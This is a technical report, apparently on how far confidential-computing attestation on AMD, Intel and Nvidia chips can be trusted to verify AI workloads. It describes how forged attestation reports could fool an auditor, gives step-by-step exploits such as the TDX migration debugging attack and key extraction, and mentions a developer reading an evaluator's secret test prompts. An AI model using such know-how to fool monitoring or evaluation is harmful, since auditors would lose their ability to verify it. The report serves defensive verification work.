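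A VCEK certificate identifies the individual chip, and some cloud companies don't want their customers to have that information. AMD offers these companies a versioned loaded endorsement key (VLEK) instead. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a secret 256-bit seed for each combination of cloud company and processor family, and enclaive says explicitly that AMD's service maintains these seeds. The cloud company loads the keys derived from them onto its machines.

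Asad and colleagues consider the two keys equivalent as proof of genuine AMD hardware. That may be true for a cloud customer, but an AI auditor usually needs to know which chip signed the report. All of a cloud company's Milan machines with the same firmware sign with the same VLEK, so one machine could sign reports in place of a thousand others, and the reports would tell an auditor very little about how many chips there are or where they are. Anyone who stole that VLEK could also impersonate all of those machines.

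The auditor can avoid this by accepting only reports signed with the VCEK. The software inside the virtual machine can choose which key signs its report, according to *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* in the Linux kernel docs.

### Nvidia certifies the key and supplies the right answers

According to Edgeless Systems, each H100 GPU has a private key fused in at production, and Nvidia certifies the public half. Gloria Z describes how the GPU uses this identity to generate the attestation key that signs its reports. The Edgeless Systems account leaves open whether the chip generates the fused key itself and releases only the public half, or factory equipment generates the key and writes it into the chip. In the second case, Nvidia or a contractor could keep a copy. The difference matters a great deal to an auditor, but a finished GPU looks the same either way.

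An auditor depends on Nvidia for the key and also for the reference values that the GPU's measurements are checked against. CENSUS lists what the GPU measures: the firmware image it boots from, its fuse settings, and the firmware that the driver loads into it. Nvidia could approve a special firmware version for one customer by adding that version's hash to the reference values, and any GPU running it with a genuine key would pass.

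An auditor who accepts the signed result, or token, from Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service without looking at the GPU's own report is trusting the service's signature. Nvidia could then issue a false pass without using any GPU's key. Intel's equivalent service, Intel Trust Authority, raises the same problem. CENSUS recommends that users compare Intel's token with the original report. In testing, it found a bug that showed the danger was real, and it reported the bug to Intel.

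Adding more verifiers doesn't reduce the need to trust a company if they all rely on that company's answer. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that rents out machines belonging to many independent owners. Its authors work at Manifold Labs, which runs the network, and at Intel. About every 72 minutes, each machine must attest again to one of several validators. The validators cannot query Intel's service themselves, so they forward the evidence to the network's key broker, which sends it to Intel Trust Authority. The broker also makes its own checks, but Intel still decides whether the processor is genuine.

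Using a CPU and a GPU from different manufacturers does not guard against a lie by either manufacturer, because the two chips' reports cover different things. CENSUS notes that the GPU's report does not cover the driver, which could be malicious and interfere with the encrypted session between the two chips. Evidence about the driver, like evidence about the model, comes from the CPU's report. Anyone who can forge a CPU report can present it alongside a genuine report from an Nvidia GPU.

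### How a forged report would pass

Suppose the operator of an AMD server has promised to run an approved model but wants to run a different one, and someone who controls AMD's intermediate key has agreed to help.

The helper creates a key pair on an ordinary computer and issues a certificate for it that lists the identifier of a real chip and a current firmware version. The operator routes the auditor's requests to this computer. When a nonce arrives, the computer fills in a report with the measurement of the approved software, marks debugging as off, adds the hash of the nonce and its own public key, and signs the report. All the auditor's checks succeed, and the auditor opens an encrypted connection to a machine that has no TEE.

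Gloria Z calls this dependence on a few companies' keys the "most difficult-to-accept part of TEE hardware". Neither asking for more reports nor setting a stricter rule about measurements helps, because the computer can answer every challenge and the forger can write in whatever the rule requires.

Certifying a false key leaves evidence that somebody might find, while using a copy of the real key does not. A given AMD chip with given firmware always derives the same VCEK, so if an auditor found two certificates with the same identifier and versions but different public keys, at least one would be false. A copied key comes with the chip's genuine certificate, so it creates no such conflict.

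A manufacturer can't do much with a false report by itself, since the operator, or someone who controls the operator's network, has to deliver it in place of the real one. The manufacturer would also risk its reputation. But the person with the key might not be acting for the company. It could be a bribed employee, an intruder in the certificate service, or an official with a secret court order. Under a treaty, the same government might have power over both the manufacturer and the operator, so the two would not need to arrange the deception themselves.

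### What would take these powers away?

The remedies below address different parts of the problem. The last is discussed less often, but it does the most to counter false certificates.

| Remedy | Manufacturer's knowledge of the key | Manufacturer's power to certify a false key |
|---|---|---|
| Key generated inside the chip | Removed, if the generator is honest | Remains |
| Physically unclonable function | Removed, if nobody reads the key out at the factory | Remains |
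| HSM with outside witnesses | Remains | Restricted for the root key, much less for keys in daily use |
| Public log of certificates | Remains | Remains, but using it leaves evidence |
| Auditor registers the keys itself | Remains | Removed, for that auditor |

**If the chip generated its own key**, the factory would never handle the private half. The chip would create a key pair with its own random number generator and export the public half for the manufacturer to certify. AMD would then need a new public key from the chip after each firmware update, and customers could no longer fetch certificates in advance.

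The auditor would still need to know that the numbers were random. A rigged generator could encrypt the chip's serial number with a secret that the manufacturer knows and use the result as the key. The keys would differ from chip to chip and pass every statistical test, and the manufacturer could recalculate any of them. Even if the generator were truly random, the manufacturer could certify a key that never came from a chip.

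A **physically unclonable function (PUF)** derives a key from accidental differences between chips. In one common design, the chip reads memory cells just after it powers on. Each cell settles at 0 or 1, and slight variations in its transistors make most cells settle the same way every time. Each chip has a different pattern, and the manufacturer can't choose it or reproduce it on another chip.

A few cells change between starts, so the chip has to correct errors. Suppose five cells read 10110 the first time. The chip picks either 00000 or 11111 at random, say 11111, and stores a note, 01001, marking where that differs from the reading. At the next start, the third cell flips and the reading is 10010. Flipping the bits marked in the note gives 11011, which is closer to 11111 than to 00000, so the chip takes 11111, flips the marked bits again, and recovers 10110. Someone who reads the note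 learns only that the original was either 10110 or its opposite, 01001, so the five cells provide one secret bit. A real chip would use many more cells and hash the result into a key.

Physically unclonable functions (PUFs) still seem to require trust in where a key came from, although Gloria Z treats them as an exception because they tie a cryptographic identity to a physical chip. The silicon can't be cloned, but the key is only a number, so if the factory's test equipment can read the PUF's cells, the manufacturer can keep a copy of the key that works on any computer. An auditor who receives a public key over the internet also can't tell whether it came from a PUF or a laptop, so somebody still has to certify it.

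**HSMs with outside witnesses** would put some limits on the certificate authority. AMD and Intel already keep important keys in HSMs, but their own staff run them. Representatives of other governments could attend when a manufacturer creates a root key, and the HSM could require several of them to take part each time the key is used. This is practical for AMD's root key, which is rarely used, but witnesses can't attend every signature by the intermediate key.

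The HSM could instead follow a fixed rule, such as certifying only keys that it has derived from a seed on file. The witnesses would then need evidence that the HSM was running the right program. That evidence would presumably be an attestation from the HSM, so they would have the same doubts about its manufacturer. Even with witnesses, Intel would still know the root provisioning keys, because it keeps them deliberately.

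**A public log** would make false certificates easier to discover. Certificate authorities already submit the website certificates they issue to such logs, where anyone can read the entries and can detect if one is deleted. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left, which depends on every entry. Proving that a certificate is in a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. An auditor who accepted only logged certificates would force a manufacturer to publish any false certificate before using it.

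Someone must then check the log for false certificates. On the web, a domain's owner can look for certificates they never requested. But an AI chip's owner may be complicit in the cheating, so the auditor would have to compare the log with a list of chips that inspectors had seen. An unknown identifier, or two keys for one chip and firmware version, would be grounds for an inspection. These checks would not detect a copied key, because using one requires no new certificate.

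AMD's present system is not well suited to logging the certificates it issues. Its service provides a certificate for a named chip, the certificates above it, and the revocation list, but it can't list every certificate issued. Since the service creates a new certificate for every request, a useful log would have to record identifiers, versions and public keys rather than the certificates themselves. Revoking a bad certificate would also be awkward, because revocation lists identify certificates by issuer and serial number, and AMD gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero. AMD can't revoke one chip's certificate this way without revoking those of the whole processor family, and each certificate is valid for seven years.

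**Registering keys directly** would let the auditor stop relying on the manufacturer's certificates. An inspector would go to the data centre, connect to each chip, and record its public key. From then on, the auditor would accept only the keys on its own list, even if the manufacturer had certified others. The idea already has some industry support. A specification from the Open Compute Project, a group that shares designs for data-centre equipment, covers how an organisation can discover a device's identity keys and issue certificates for them from its own authority. Intel has also described how third parties can build their own attestation infrastructure for SGX.

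This would work better on Intel's chips than on AMD's. CENSUS reports that Intel's quoting enclave always derives its attestation key from the root seal key in the same way, so the key should not change until an update changes it. An inspector could record that key. Intel could still certify a different one with the PCK, but the auditor would reject it. To forge a report, Intel would need the root seal key, which it says it does not keep. On an AMD chip, the inspector would record the VCEK, which AMD can probably calculate. Registration would therefore stop false certificates, but AMD could probably still sign false reports with a copy of the registered key.

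The auditor has to register keys at the machine, because over a network they might register the forger's computer instead. This would be a lot of work at a site with tens of thousands of chips, especially if firmware updates change the keys and inspectors have to come back. An inspector at the server can establish which package a key came from, but not how the circuits inside generated it or whether the firmware would output it to someone who knew the right command.

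## How much of the firmware can outsiders read and check?

The second assumption behind an attestation report is that the firmware does what its supplier claims. To check this, an auditor has to read the source code, confirm that the binary (the machine code the manufacturer ships) came from that source, and confirm that the chip loaded that binary. Outsiders can do nearly all of this for one important part of Intel's firmware, but they can't read the source code for most of the rest.

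### What the manufacturers publish

An Intel processor with TDX runs several layers of code as it starts, and a flaw in an early layer can undermine everything loaded after it. The first layer is the boot ROM, which is code fixed in the silicon. Gloria Z writes that it runs unconditionally at power-on and can check the signature on the next stage. Microcode translates the processor's instructions into operations on its circuits. Intel's microcode updates also contain a program, MCHECK, which checks that memory is set up safely before TDX starts. Two loaders then install the TDX module, which manages the protected virtual machines, and the quoting enclave signs their reports.

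| Code | Source | What outsiders receive | Can they rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel boot ROM | Closed | Nothing separate from the chip | No |
| Intel microcode and MCHECK | Closed | Encrypted updates | No |
| Intel TDX loaders | Published | Source and build instructions | Yes, according to Intel |
| Intel TDX module | Published | Source, build instructions and signed binaries | Yes, according to Intel |
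| Intel quoting enclave | Published | Source and signed binary | Yes, but without Intel's signature |
| AMD SEV firmware | Published for one version | Incomplete source and signed binaries | No |
| AMD boot code and microcode | Closed | Binary updates | No |
| Nvidia H100 firmware | Closed | Signed binaries | No |

Intel has published the most firmware source code. Its list of TDX source releases begins with version 1.0 in August 2022, and its *tdx-module* repository says the code is published so that people can review it and reproduce the official binary. MCHECK is the most worrying gap. Intel delivers it encrypted, so outsiders can't even study the binary. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review*, by Aktas, Cohen and colleagues (2023) at Google, warns that a flaw in MCHECK could compromise the whole start-up chain and every virtual machine that depends on it.

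In 2023, AMD published source code for the SEV firmware that runs on its secure processor. The code covers only version 1.55.25, for fourth-generation EPYC (Genoa) processors. The repository has no build files and lacks some files that the code refers to, so nobody can compile the firmware from it. It also omits the secure processor's boot code, which runs before the SEV firmware. AMD's licence lets people use and modify the code to evaluate it on AMD hardware, but AMD does not accept contributions.

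Nvidia publishes the source of its Linux kernel driver, which runs on the CPU, but not of the firmware that runs on the GPU. Gu and colleagues had to piece together their account of the H100's confidential computing mode from scattered public information. Even if the firmware's hash matches Nvidia's reference value, an auditor can't read the source code to see what the firmware does.

### Why published source is not enough

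A manufacturer could publish clean source code but ship a binary with something added. The usual way to rule this out is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same bytes. This requires the manufacturer to fix details such as the compiler version, date and local folder names in advance.

An auditor can check whether the TDX module on a running machine matches the published source. The attestation report contains a field called MRSEAM, a hash of the TDX module that the processor loaded. The auditor compiles the published source, hashes the resulting binary and compares that hash with MRSEAM. If the two match, the module identified in the report was built from the source the auditor read.

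A user called a-s-m-asadujjaman pointed out in *Reproducibility of MRSEAM for Intel TDX* (2024) that reproducing the build requires the original build date, build number and update version, which software inside the virtual machine cannot read. An auditor who sees an unfamiliar hash therefore can't work out from the attestation report how to reproduce it. Intel publishes signed binaries, so the auditor should be able to hash each one until one matches, then rebuild that release.

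The larger problem is that closed code produces the evidence of which TDX module is running. Aktas and colleagues explain that microcode creates the report that the quoting enclave signs. Malicious microcode from Intel could run an altered TDX module and put the published module's hash in the report. The report identifies the microcode only by a security version number, which Intel assigns. Publishing the TDX module makes mistakes in it much easier to find, but someone who suspects Intel of cheating still has to trust the microcode.

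AMD's reports are less informative because they identify the firmware only by version number. For example, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* told customers they could confirm the fix for one serious AMD flaw by checking for at least version 4 of the boot code, version 24 of the SEV-SNP firmware and version 219 of the microcode. This check can reveal that the operator has not updated the machine. But AMD could sign two different binaries with the same version number, and its customers' reports would look identical. Even if AMD published complete source code with a reproducible build, an auditor would have no firmware hash in the report to compare with the result.

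Version numbers can also be out of date. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) found that when an operator updates microcode on a running Intel machine, the reports do not show the change until the quoting enclave restarts. The virtual machine is not notified of the restart, so it does not know when to request a new report. An auditor would have to request reports regularly and still could not be sure how long a machine had been running an unsafe version.

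Anyone can build Intel's SGX enclaves from source, but the copies are useless without Intel's signature, as a contributor explained in a request to Fedora, a Linux distribution that normally compiles its own software. An auditor can therefore use a rebuilt enclave to check Intel's version, but not to replace it. If the auditor finds a flaw, only Intel can issue a fix that the chip will accept.

### What Google's reviewers found

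Manufacturers sometimes show closed code to reviewers they choose. Google, which rents out confidential virtual machines and wants to know whether they are safe, has done the best-documented reviews.

Google's review of AMD began in 2021 and examined the secure processor in the third-generation EPYC chips, called Milan. Google Cloud's *Security through collaboration* says that two Google security teams worked with AMD's engineers for several months. *Securing the Unseen*, a presentation by Google reviewers, says they had access to hardware, design documents and source code. Tom's Hardware's *AMD, Google Partner in Unprecedented, EPYC Cybersecurity Effort* reports that they found 19 vulnerabilities, which AMD fixed. The flaws described in Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues' *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing Security Review* (2022) include one that exposed a virtual machine's launch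 secrets after the machine had been deactivated, and another that leaked private data by reading past the end of a block of memory. Shen and Qin later extracted the secret seed behind the attestation keys from Milan chips, so even a review with this much access did not make the firmware safe.

Google then spent nine months in 2022 reviewing the first version of TDX before its release. Intel supplied private documentation and the source of the TDX module and its loaders, answered questions through a shared issue tracker, and met regularly with the reviewers, Aktas and colleagues. They considered 81 possible lines of attack and confirmed ten security issues. Intel fixed nine in the code and addressed the tenth by changing its instructions to companies that write server start-up firmware.

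The most serious issue scored 9.3 out of 10 on the industry's standard severity scale. One of the loaders mishandled interrupts (signals that make a processor stop and do something else) when it handed control back to ordinary software. An attacker could use this to run code in the processor's privileged mode and take over every protected virtual machine. Only two of the ten issues were memory errors, which a safer programming language would prevent. Most were logic errors, which are harder to eliminate.

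The reviewers had no test machines, microcode or hardware designs, and Intel did not give them MCHECK's source code. They also did not review the quoting enclave. They concluded that TDX met "a high security bar", but acknowledged that parts of the review rested on trust.

Swidowski and colleagues returned to TDX in the second and third quarters of 2025. Version 1.5 had added 34,862 lines of code, mainly so that cloud companies could move a running virtual machine from one server to another. This time Google had a machine on which to test attacks. It found five vulnerabilities in the production release, four of them moderate, with scores between 4.1 and 4.4. The fifth, at 7.9, allowed a server's owner to take complete control of a protected virtual machine:

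1. The host begins importing a virtual machine and interrupts the import after its settings have arrived.
2. The host calls the function for creating a new virtual machine, asks for debugging to be on, and deliberately makes another setting invalid.
3. The TDX module turns debugging on, reaches the invalid setting and returns an error, but does not turn debugging off again.
4. The host resumes the import. The module does not recheck the settings, so the virtual machine arrives with debugging on, and the host can read the key that protects its contents.

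The attack would have worked even against an auditor who did everything right. The virtual machine could pass attestation with debugging off, receive its secrets, and then become readable when the operator migrated it. The operator didn't need a second server, because one machine could act as both sender and receiver. Google recommends checking the attestation report to confirm that migration is disabled, and says it never enabled migration for its own customers.

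Microsoft and Intel had also reviewed version 1.5 and found several vulnerabilities. Google found more, which shows how much one competent team can miss in code of this size. Google's review also suggests that publishing source code will become more useful as AI tools improve. The reviewers had Google's Gemini model search 97 of the module's functions for places where the processor might leak data through speculative execution, in which it runs instructions before knowing whether they are needed. The search took five hours and produced about 200 reports, which people narrowed to 16 plausible leaks in about three days. Intel had already fixed nine of these and accepted that five more affected security. The other two could not be exploited on current processors.

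A rival government or a university could run a similar search on the published module, but not on MCHECK. Intel had still not made MCHECK's source available for Google's second review, almost three years after the first review was published. The second review also excluded the quoting enclave, attacks that observe patterns of memory access, and a program, not yet ready, that helps manage migration.

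### Publishing binaries, or a reviewer's verdict

Private Cloud Compute is Apple's group of servers for AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. Apple has committed to publishing the software image of every production version, generally within 90 days of adding that version's measurement to a public log. A user's device sends data only to a server that attests to running a logged version. The images include an unencrypted boot loader and the operating system of Apple's security processor, and researchers can run the images in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple has released source code for only some components, so researchers have to work out much of the rest from machine code, which is slow but possible.

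Apple's public log makes it harder to target one user with special software, because Apple would have to list the altered version there. AMD and Nvidia could similarly publish every signed firmware binary, even if they kept the source closed. But Apple designs the chips, writes the firmware, certifies the keys and is responsible for the service. If its hardware misreported what a server was running, the log would not reveal it.

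The Open Compute Project's Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme (SAFE) is meant for manufacturers that don't want to publish their firmware. The manufacturer hires a security firm from an approved list and shows it the source code. The firm writes a full report for the manufacturer and a short public one, which identifies the firmware by its hash and lists any unfixed flaws. A data-centre owner can then check that a device runs reviewed firmware.

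SAFE would help an auditor of Nvidia GPUs because Nvidia's attestation reports already contain firmware hashes. A reviewer could confirm that a particular hash belongs to code it has read, so the auditor would not have to rely on Nvidia's word alone. AMD's attestation reports do not contain a firmware hash, so an auditor could not use the reviewed hash to check which firmware an AMD processor was running. In both cases the manufacturer chooses and pays the reviewer, so a reviewer that wants more work has some reason to be lenient.

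### Why the code stays closed

Manufacturers have commercial reasons to keep firmware and microcode secret. Both can reveal to competitors how a chip works, and they may include code licensed from other companies that the manufacturer has no right to publish. These are reasonable objections to publishing all of the code, but not to letting inspectors read it under a confidentiality agreement, as the access given to Google's reviewers shows.

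Manufacturers also argue that publishing firmware helps attackers. Publication does make flaws easier to find, for defenders as well as attackers. Secrecy is weakest against the attackers that matter most under a treaty, because a state intelligence agency may be able to steal the source code or extract the binary from a chip. Secrecy keeps out those without such resources, including most independent researchers.

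The case for temporary secrecy is stronger. Google had found its five TDX vulnerabilities by the third quarter of 2025, Intel supplied fixes between September and December, and the two companies agreed to publish the details in February 2026. Cloud companies needed months to test the update because a faulty TDX module would disrupt every protected machine. Customers also needed time to change which versions they accept. Publishing earlier would have exposed unpatched machines.

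For those months, though, two American companies knew how to break into a type of machine that a treaty might rely on. Everyone else saw attestation reports that gave the latest firmware version and showed no sign of a problem. Google says none of its customers was exposed to the worst flaw and that it found no sign of anyone exploiting the others. A Chinese auditor could not check this for machines elsewhere, or find out whether anyone had told the US government. A treaty could require manufacturers to notify both sides of such flaws at the same time, but each government would then have a working attack on the other's machines until the fix arrived.

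### What can a government that was not in the room conclude?

A government that took no part in a confidential review can still learn from it that skilled people examined the firmware and found serious mistakes, which the manufacturer fixed. Google also has good reason to be thorough, since a flaw would harm its own cloud customers. But Google is a large customer of Intel's and is subject to the same government, so a rival state might doubt that Google would report a backdoor placed in the firmware at that government's request.

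The reviewers were also mainly looking for accidental flaws. Aktas and colleagues describe their primary goal as assurance that TDX is secure, works as expected and "has no obvious defects". A competent saboteur would avoid obvious defects and write something that looks like an ordinary bug. The debugging flaw in TDX 1.5 would have made an effective backdoor because it gave the operator full access, left the original attestation report looking normal, and consisted of one function that failed to clean up after an error. Nothing suggests that Intel put it there on purpose, but neither Google nor a government that distrusted Intel could rule that out by reading the code.

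Because the TDX module's source is published, the excluded government's engineers can read it, rebuild it, and check the hash against reports from machines they care about. For microcode, MCHECK and Nvidia's firmware, the government would need to send reviewers to the manufacturer. They could read the source, watch the manufacturer compile and encrypt an update, and record the hash of the resulting file. Inspectors could later compare that hash with the hash of the update file on a server, without either side publishing the code. The reviewers would have to return for every update, and the manufacturer's home government would have to allow the visits.

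This comparison would not work for the boot ROM, because it has no update file. The reviewers could read its source at the manufacturer's offices, but they would have to examine a particular chip to confirm that it contains the same code.

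## What have outside tests of deployed chips found?

Anyone can buy a server and test its chips without the manufacturer's permission. Researchers who did so have taken secret keys from machines with the latest firmware, and some of the flaws they found will last as long as the hardware.

| Finding | Access needed | What the researchers obtained | Manufacturer's response | Is there a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
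| Microcode-signature flaw, AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 (February 2025) | Administrator's control of the server | The ability to load altered microcode | AMD issued updates | Yes, through each machine's maker |
| WireTap, Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon (September 2025) | Physical | A key that signs false SGX reports | Intel calls physical attacks out of scope | No |
| TEE.fail, recent Intel and AMD server processors (October 2025) | Physical, plus administrator's control | On Intel, keys that can vouch for false reports; on AMD, keys belonging to software in a confidential virtual machine | Both call physical attacks out of scope | No |
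| StackWarp, AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 (January 2026) | Administrator's control | The ability to interfere with software in a confidential virtual machine | AMD issued updates | Yes |
| Root seed, AMD Milan (May 2026) | Administrator's control, including of the stored firmware | The seed behind all of a chip's attestation keys | AMD's expert saw no need to act | No |

### Keys from fully updated Intel servers

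TEE.fail matters most for AI verification because it led to false reports that passed every check. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues recovered a provisioning certification key (PCK) from an Intel server with the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest level of trust. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, the attack took about 15 minutes, and a forged TDX report with nonsensical measurements passed as UpToDate.

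An operator with a stolen PCK can forge reports just as Intel can with its own copy. An auditor who had registered the machine's real attestation key in person would reject these forgeries. But Chuang and colleagues also extracted a secret from a different enclave without using the PCK, so an operator could probably extract the registered key too.

The team also defeated Nvidia's GPU attestation without taking a key from a GPU. They presented a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as their own and ran AI software with no TEE protection. This worked because Nvidia's system relies on the confidential virtual machine on the CPU, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains.

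The result on AMD was narrower. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists AMD attestation keys among what TEE.fail extracted, but Chuang and colleagues claim only to have extracted signing keys that belonged to software inside a confidential virtual machine. Extracting such a key would still be serious for an auditor, since a monitoring program might use it to sign its usage log.

### Attacks that need no physical access

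Shen and Qin used software alone to extract the Milan seed, which yields the chip's keys for every firmware version. Switching to the cloud company's alternative key, the VLEK, would probably not help, because the chip's own key protects the VLEK on its way to the machine.

The researchers reported the attack to AMD in two halves. On 6 January 2026, they told AMD that they could run their own code on the secure processor. AMD first planned to publish on 24 February, then asked them to wait until 12 May because the flaw also affected some of its workstation processors. On 8 April, they reported the second half, which extracts the seed. AMD replied on 29 April that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket". AMD said this was because the second half depends on the first, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

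Auditors do depend on the chip manufacturer, but that is a weak reason to do nothing. In 2021, AMD disclosed a flaw in its Milan chips. Because the flaw is in the boot ROM, AMD could not remove it from chips it had already sold, so it raised the firmware's version number instead. Shen and Qin think this was effective until they extracted the seed. An auditor now cannot tell a genuine Milan report from a forged one, and the safest policy is to reject the whole generation.

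Shen and Qin demonstrated the full attack only on Milan, and AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips have an extra check that blocks the first half of the attack. Shen and Qin also cite 2021 research in which Buhren and colleagues used physical access to extract such seeds from Zen 1 to Zen 3 chips.

The microcode flaw was a more basic mistake. A processor should accept a microcode update only if AMD has signed it. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that AMD based the signature check on a function that is unsafe for this purpose once someone knows its key, and that extracting the key from one chip would expose every chip that shared it. AMD had used an example key printed in a US government standard, and kept using it until at least Zen 4. Google's researchers could therefore get a chip to accept microcode that AMD had not approved.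 AMD rated the flaw's severity 7.2 out of 10 and acknowledged that it could let an attacker read and alter a protected virtual machine.

An operator may be able to read users' data without stealing a key or changing any code. Unmitigated Risk describes TDXRay, a 2026 attack by researchers at UC San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google. They reconstructed users' prompts to an AI model word for word by observing a TDX machine's patterns of memory access, without breaking the encryption. If an outside evaluator ran secret test questions on a developer's server, the developer might be able to read them and prepare the model for the next test.

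### How an auditor recovers trust after a flaw

After an ordinary firmware flaw, the manufacturer releases a fixed version with a higher number, and auditors refuse reports signed under the old one. They must do so because the chip may still run the old firmware. On Milan, for example, an operator can reinstall an early boot loader that AMD once signed. For each flaw in its May bulletin, AMD (2026) lists the version values to look for in an attestation report, to help auditors set the minimum version they accept.

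If auditors raise the minimum immediately, they reject honest operators who are still waiting for an update, but waiting means accepting machines they know are vulnerable. The research project SGX.Fail drew attention to the second problem in 2022. According to Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable Intel machines kept their trusted status for months after researchers disclosed the flaws.

Recovery from AMD's microcode flaw was also slow. Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December. The computer maker ASUS accidentally revealed in January that a patch existed, and Google and AMD announced the flaw on 3 February 2025. AMD did not add Zen 5, its newest design, to the list of affected products until 7 April, so for two months a customer reading the list would have thought those chips were safe. A year later, Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) still told administrators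 that an operating-system update could not fully solve the problem and that they needed new start-up firmware from each machine's manufacturer.

Companies that distribute these fixes often cannot check them. Red Hat says in *CVE-2024-56161* that it has "very limited to no visibility and control" over the binary files it passes on from hardware vendors.

A stolen key is a harder problem, because the machine it came from may already have the latest firmware. The usual remedy is revocation, in which the manufacturer adds the key's certificate to a public list and auditors reject anything the key signs. But someone has to discover the theft first, and on AMD's chips revocation would affect the whole processor family.

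According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a factory reset gives a machine with Intel chips a new identity. Under a planned Intel scheme, operators would sign statements about which identities belong to their machines, so forged reports under an old identity would fail. This would help an honest operator whose key was stolen, but a dishonest operator could extract a new key after the reset. Inspectors would therefore have to witness the reset and then guard the machine.

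Some flaws are in parts that no update can reach:

- **Boot ROM** can change only in the next generation of chips, which is where AMD corrected the flaw in Milan.
- **Fused secrets** are permanent too. Unmitigated Risk reports that in March 2026 Mark Ermolov extracted a root key for SGX from Gemini Lake, a low-power Intel chip for consumer devices. Intel cannot replace that key, although nobody has demonstrated the same attack on its current server chips.
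- **Memory-encryption circuits** do their work in hardware because software would be far too slow. Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change them, according to Chuang and colleagues.

The weakness in the memory encryption comes from a deliberate trade-off of security against capacity and performance. On current server chips, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so someone watching the memory can recognise repeats. Intel's older SGX design for personal computers prevented this by varying the encryption with every write, but it covered at most 512 megabytes, and servers now need to protect up to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel discontinued the older design partly because of its performance, and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

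### When the operator is the party being checked

Intel and AMD do not regard TEE.fail as a failure of their products because they consider such physical attacks out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains this position while confirming that the research extends to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason for planning no mitigations.

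The manufacturers can fairly say they announced this limit in advance, since AMD's 2020 white paper excludes attacks on the memory connections. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". His objection is fair given how companies sell the technology. Unmitigated Risk summarises the marketing as a promise that even the infrastructure provider cannot access the customer's data, yet that provider has physical access to every server.

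For most cloud customers, the exclusion is tolerable. An outsider attacking a server in a Google data centre would have to get equipment past armed guards and biometric locks, attach it to a running machine and leave. A cloud company that attacked its own customers this way would need several employees to keep quiet, and any of them could ruin its business by talking.

In an AI inspection, the organization being inspected controls physical access to the machines. An AI company or a state could attach the equipment in its own building with nobody watching, and the equipment would cost very little compared with the server. If every machine took 15 minutes, extracting keys from 1,000 of them would take 250 hours, or about ten days with one set of equipment. Physical tampering is therefore the attack that an auditor has most reason to expect, and the manufacturers exclude it from their security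 promises. On these processors, an attestation report is good evidence only if something else, such as seals, cameras or resident inspectors, shows that the operator has not tampered with the machine.

That protection would have to begin before the operator received the chip. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question on Intel's forum, Elod points out that someone could extract a key months or years before a processor is installed and use it later. Second-hand processors are an obvious risk. Sealing a server would not invalidate a key that an owner had already copied.

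### Were any of the flaws deliberate?

These findings do not show that any manufacturer weakened a chip on purpose. The example key in AMD's microcode check would have made a poor backdoor, because any rival who recognised it could have used it too. The memory encryption has an ordinary commercial explanation. Shen and Qin could not tell whether the hardware lacked a protection for Milan's seed or AMD had shipped the chip with that protection switched off. Either could be an oversight. But as with the debugging flaw in Intel's TDX, an innocent explanation would not satisfy a government that already distrusts the manufacturer.

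The findings are better evidence of how long mistakes last. The first Zen chips went on sale in 2017, and Google reported the flaw in their microcode check seven years later. Milan had been on sale for about five years before Shen and Qin extracted its seed with software. In both cases the researchers first had to work out how the hardware operated, because AMD had not documented it. Shen and Qin add that AMD's security bulletins describe most flaws in too little technical detail for outsiders to study them. Better documentation would probably have shortened the delay, but it would also have helped attackers.

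The number of published flaws is a poor guide to how many remain. Researchers test what they can afford and understand, so a chip with few known flaws may be well made or may have been tested little. For example, none of the attacks described here took a key from an Nvidia GPU, but Nvidia's firmware is closed and outsiders know less about it. People who find flaws also don't always publish them. An intelligence agency that extracted Milan's seed in 2021, for instance, would have had strong reasons to keep the flaw secret.

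## Could a chip be altered before delivery without anyone knowing?

The flaws researchers have found in deployed chips look like mistakes, but a saboteur would try to leave something harder to find. A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, concealed alteration of a chip's circuits. A Trojan in the design would break the third assumption behind an attestation report, that the design enforces the isolation. One added during fabrication would break the fourth, that the finished chip matches the design.

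### From the design to the data centre

The manufacturer uses a programming-like language to describe what the circuits should do, and adds circuit blocks licensed from other companies. Software tools turn the description into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout, which gives the exact shapes in each layer of the chip. The foundry makes masks, the stencils that print those shapes, and uses them to make the chips. AMD and Nvidia rely on the Taiwanese foundry TSMC for their most advanced chips, while Intel makes many of its own. Other companies may package, test and ship the chips.

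| Stage | Who could make a change | Which later check should catch it | What could slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed blocks | The company that sells the block | The manufacturer's simulations and code review | Behaviour that only a very rare input activates |
| Design tools | Anyone who tampers with a tool or a software library inside it | Comparison of the netlist with the original description | A change hidden by a second compromised tool |
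| The manufacturer's own design | An employee, or the management | Review by colleagues | Anything the management wants |
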